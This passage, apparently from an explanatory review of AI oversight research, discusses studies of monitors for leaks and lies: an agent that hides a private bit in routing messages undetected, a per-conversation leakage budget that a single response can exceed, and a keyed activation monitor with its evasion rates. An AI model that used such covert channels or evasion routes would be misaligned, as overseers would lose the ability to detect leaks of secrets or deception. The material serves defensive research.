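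| Adaptation | Any strategy | Can disguise requests or spread a leak over several turns | Can practise on substitute monitors with other keys |

Pandey and colleagues make generous assumptions about the monitor's information. It is given how often each private state occurs, how an authorised agent would write, and the exact distribution of the messages sent, but not which private state produced which message. They prove that the leakage could still be anything from zero up to a maximum set by the distributions of private states and messages. The same is true of multiplicative g-leakage.

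In their example, an agent reads an incident record and sends one of 16 routes plus an extra bit. An honest agent chooses the extra bit at random, while a leaking agent copies a private bit from the record. If the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both agents send each possible message equally often and always choose the correct route. But each message from the honest agent carries 4 bits about the record, while each message from the leaking agent carries 5. A monitor couldn't tell the agents apart even with the correct route for each message, but with the private bit it could identify the sender from a single message 75% of the time.

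An overseer is in a similar position after deployment, with many activations but no labels to show which answers are lies. Applying the theorem to a probe is an analogy, but the arithmetic is the same. The probe from the comparison of two denials would flag 48.5% of an even mix of lies and honest denials. Suppose further training leaves that rate unchanged. The probe's leakage could then be anywhere from zero, if it now flags lies and honest denials equally often, to 0.90 bits, so a steady alarm rate is no evidence that a monitor still works.

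Pandey and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for every possible sender when trusted software passes on only the route, chosen from a fixed list. A message with the correct route then reveals nothing beyond that route, so only wrong routes can leak additional private data. If the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every route, and a share e of messages has the wrong route, the messages reveal at most 2e bits about the private bit beyond what the true route reveals.

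The test used synthetic records and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. When the sender was altered to leak the private bit, a receiver recovered it in all 8,192 rounds. The altered sender's routing accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender. Three monitors with no knowledge of how the leak worked had AUROCs of about 0.5, which is chance level. When only the route was passed on, the same decoder recovered the bit 49.95% of the time, and the theorem limited the leakage to about 0.03 bits for any decoder. The 2e limit is a theorem, but the detection rates are estimates for one model and one task. Restricting what a model can send can stop it from revealing something, but it can't force the model to reveal whether it is lying, which is what an overseer needs to know.

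Chauhan and Revankar set out to impose a maximum too, in the form of a budget for a whole conversation. If S is the secret, X_t is the user's message at turn t and R_t is the agent's response, an ideal monitor would enforce

Σ_t I(R_t; S | R_<t, X_≤t) ≤ B,

where R_<t stands for all the earlier responses, X_≤t for the user's messages so far and B for the budget in bits. Conditioning on the earlier turns prevents the monitor from counting the same information twice. The actual monitor replaces each term with an estimate from a trained neural network, and this kind of estimate is a lower bound on mutual information. A running total of 6 bits therefore doesn't rule out a leak of 60. The estimate for a single turn also can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so an agent could reveal an entire 128-bit key in one response without using up a budget of 10 bits. Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge that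 the score isn't a hard limit, and they rely on an activation probe and planted fake credentials to catch large leaks.

In a test of 50 synthetic conversations, the running score detected 90% of the attacks, compared with 12% for a classifier that judged each turn separately. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the running score's detection rate is about 78% to 97%. The attacks it missed came early in conversations that ended before the score reached the threshold. A lower bound would be more useful to an overseer, but the network learns from examples, so its estimates can fail when the channel changes.

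Aremu and colleagues instead change the channel to help the overseer, much as the mutual-information reward did for written reasoning. They train a model so that its activations point toward a secret random direction when a response is harmful and away from it otherwise. The monitor measures how closely the activations match that direction. Training lowered the model's scores on seven standard benchmarks by at most 2.2 percentage points.

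An attacker without the key can practise only on substitute monitors with other keys. At a false positive rate of 1%, an average of 37% of the harmful responses found this way escaped the real monitor, compared with 79% to 93% for three monitors without a key. Aremu and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees these rates, and in another of their tests, 68% of harmful responses escaped the keyed monitor when the same attack took no account of it. The two tests selected their prompts differently, but attackers can use whichever approach works better. Under the most successful attack tested on each monitor, 68% of harmful responses escaped the monitor with a key, and 88% to 93% escaped those without one.

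The attacker model also doesn't cover the case where the model itself adapts. A user can't query the monitor, but training that rewards unflagged answers queries it with every reward, and each reward can reveal something about the key. Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training would prevent that, but not changes like the one that followed from the KL penalty, which had nothing to do with a monitor.
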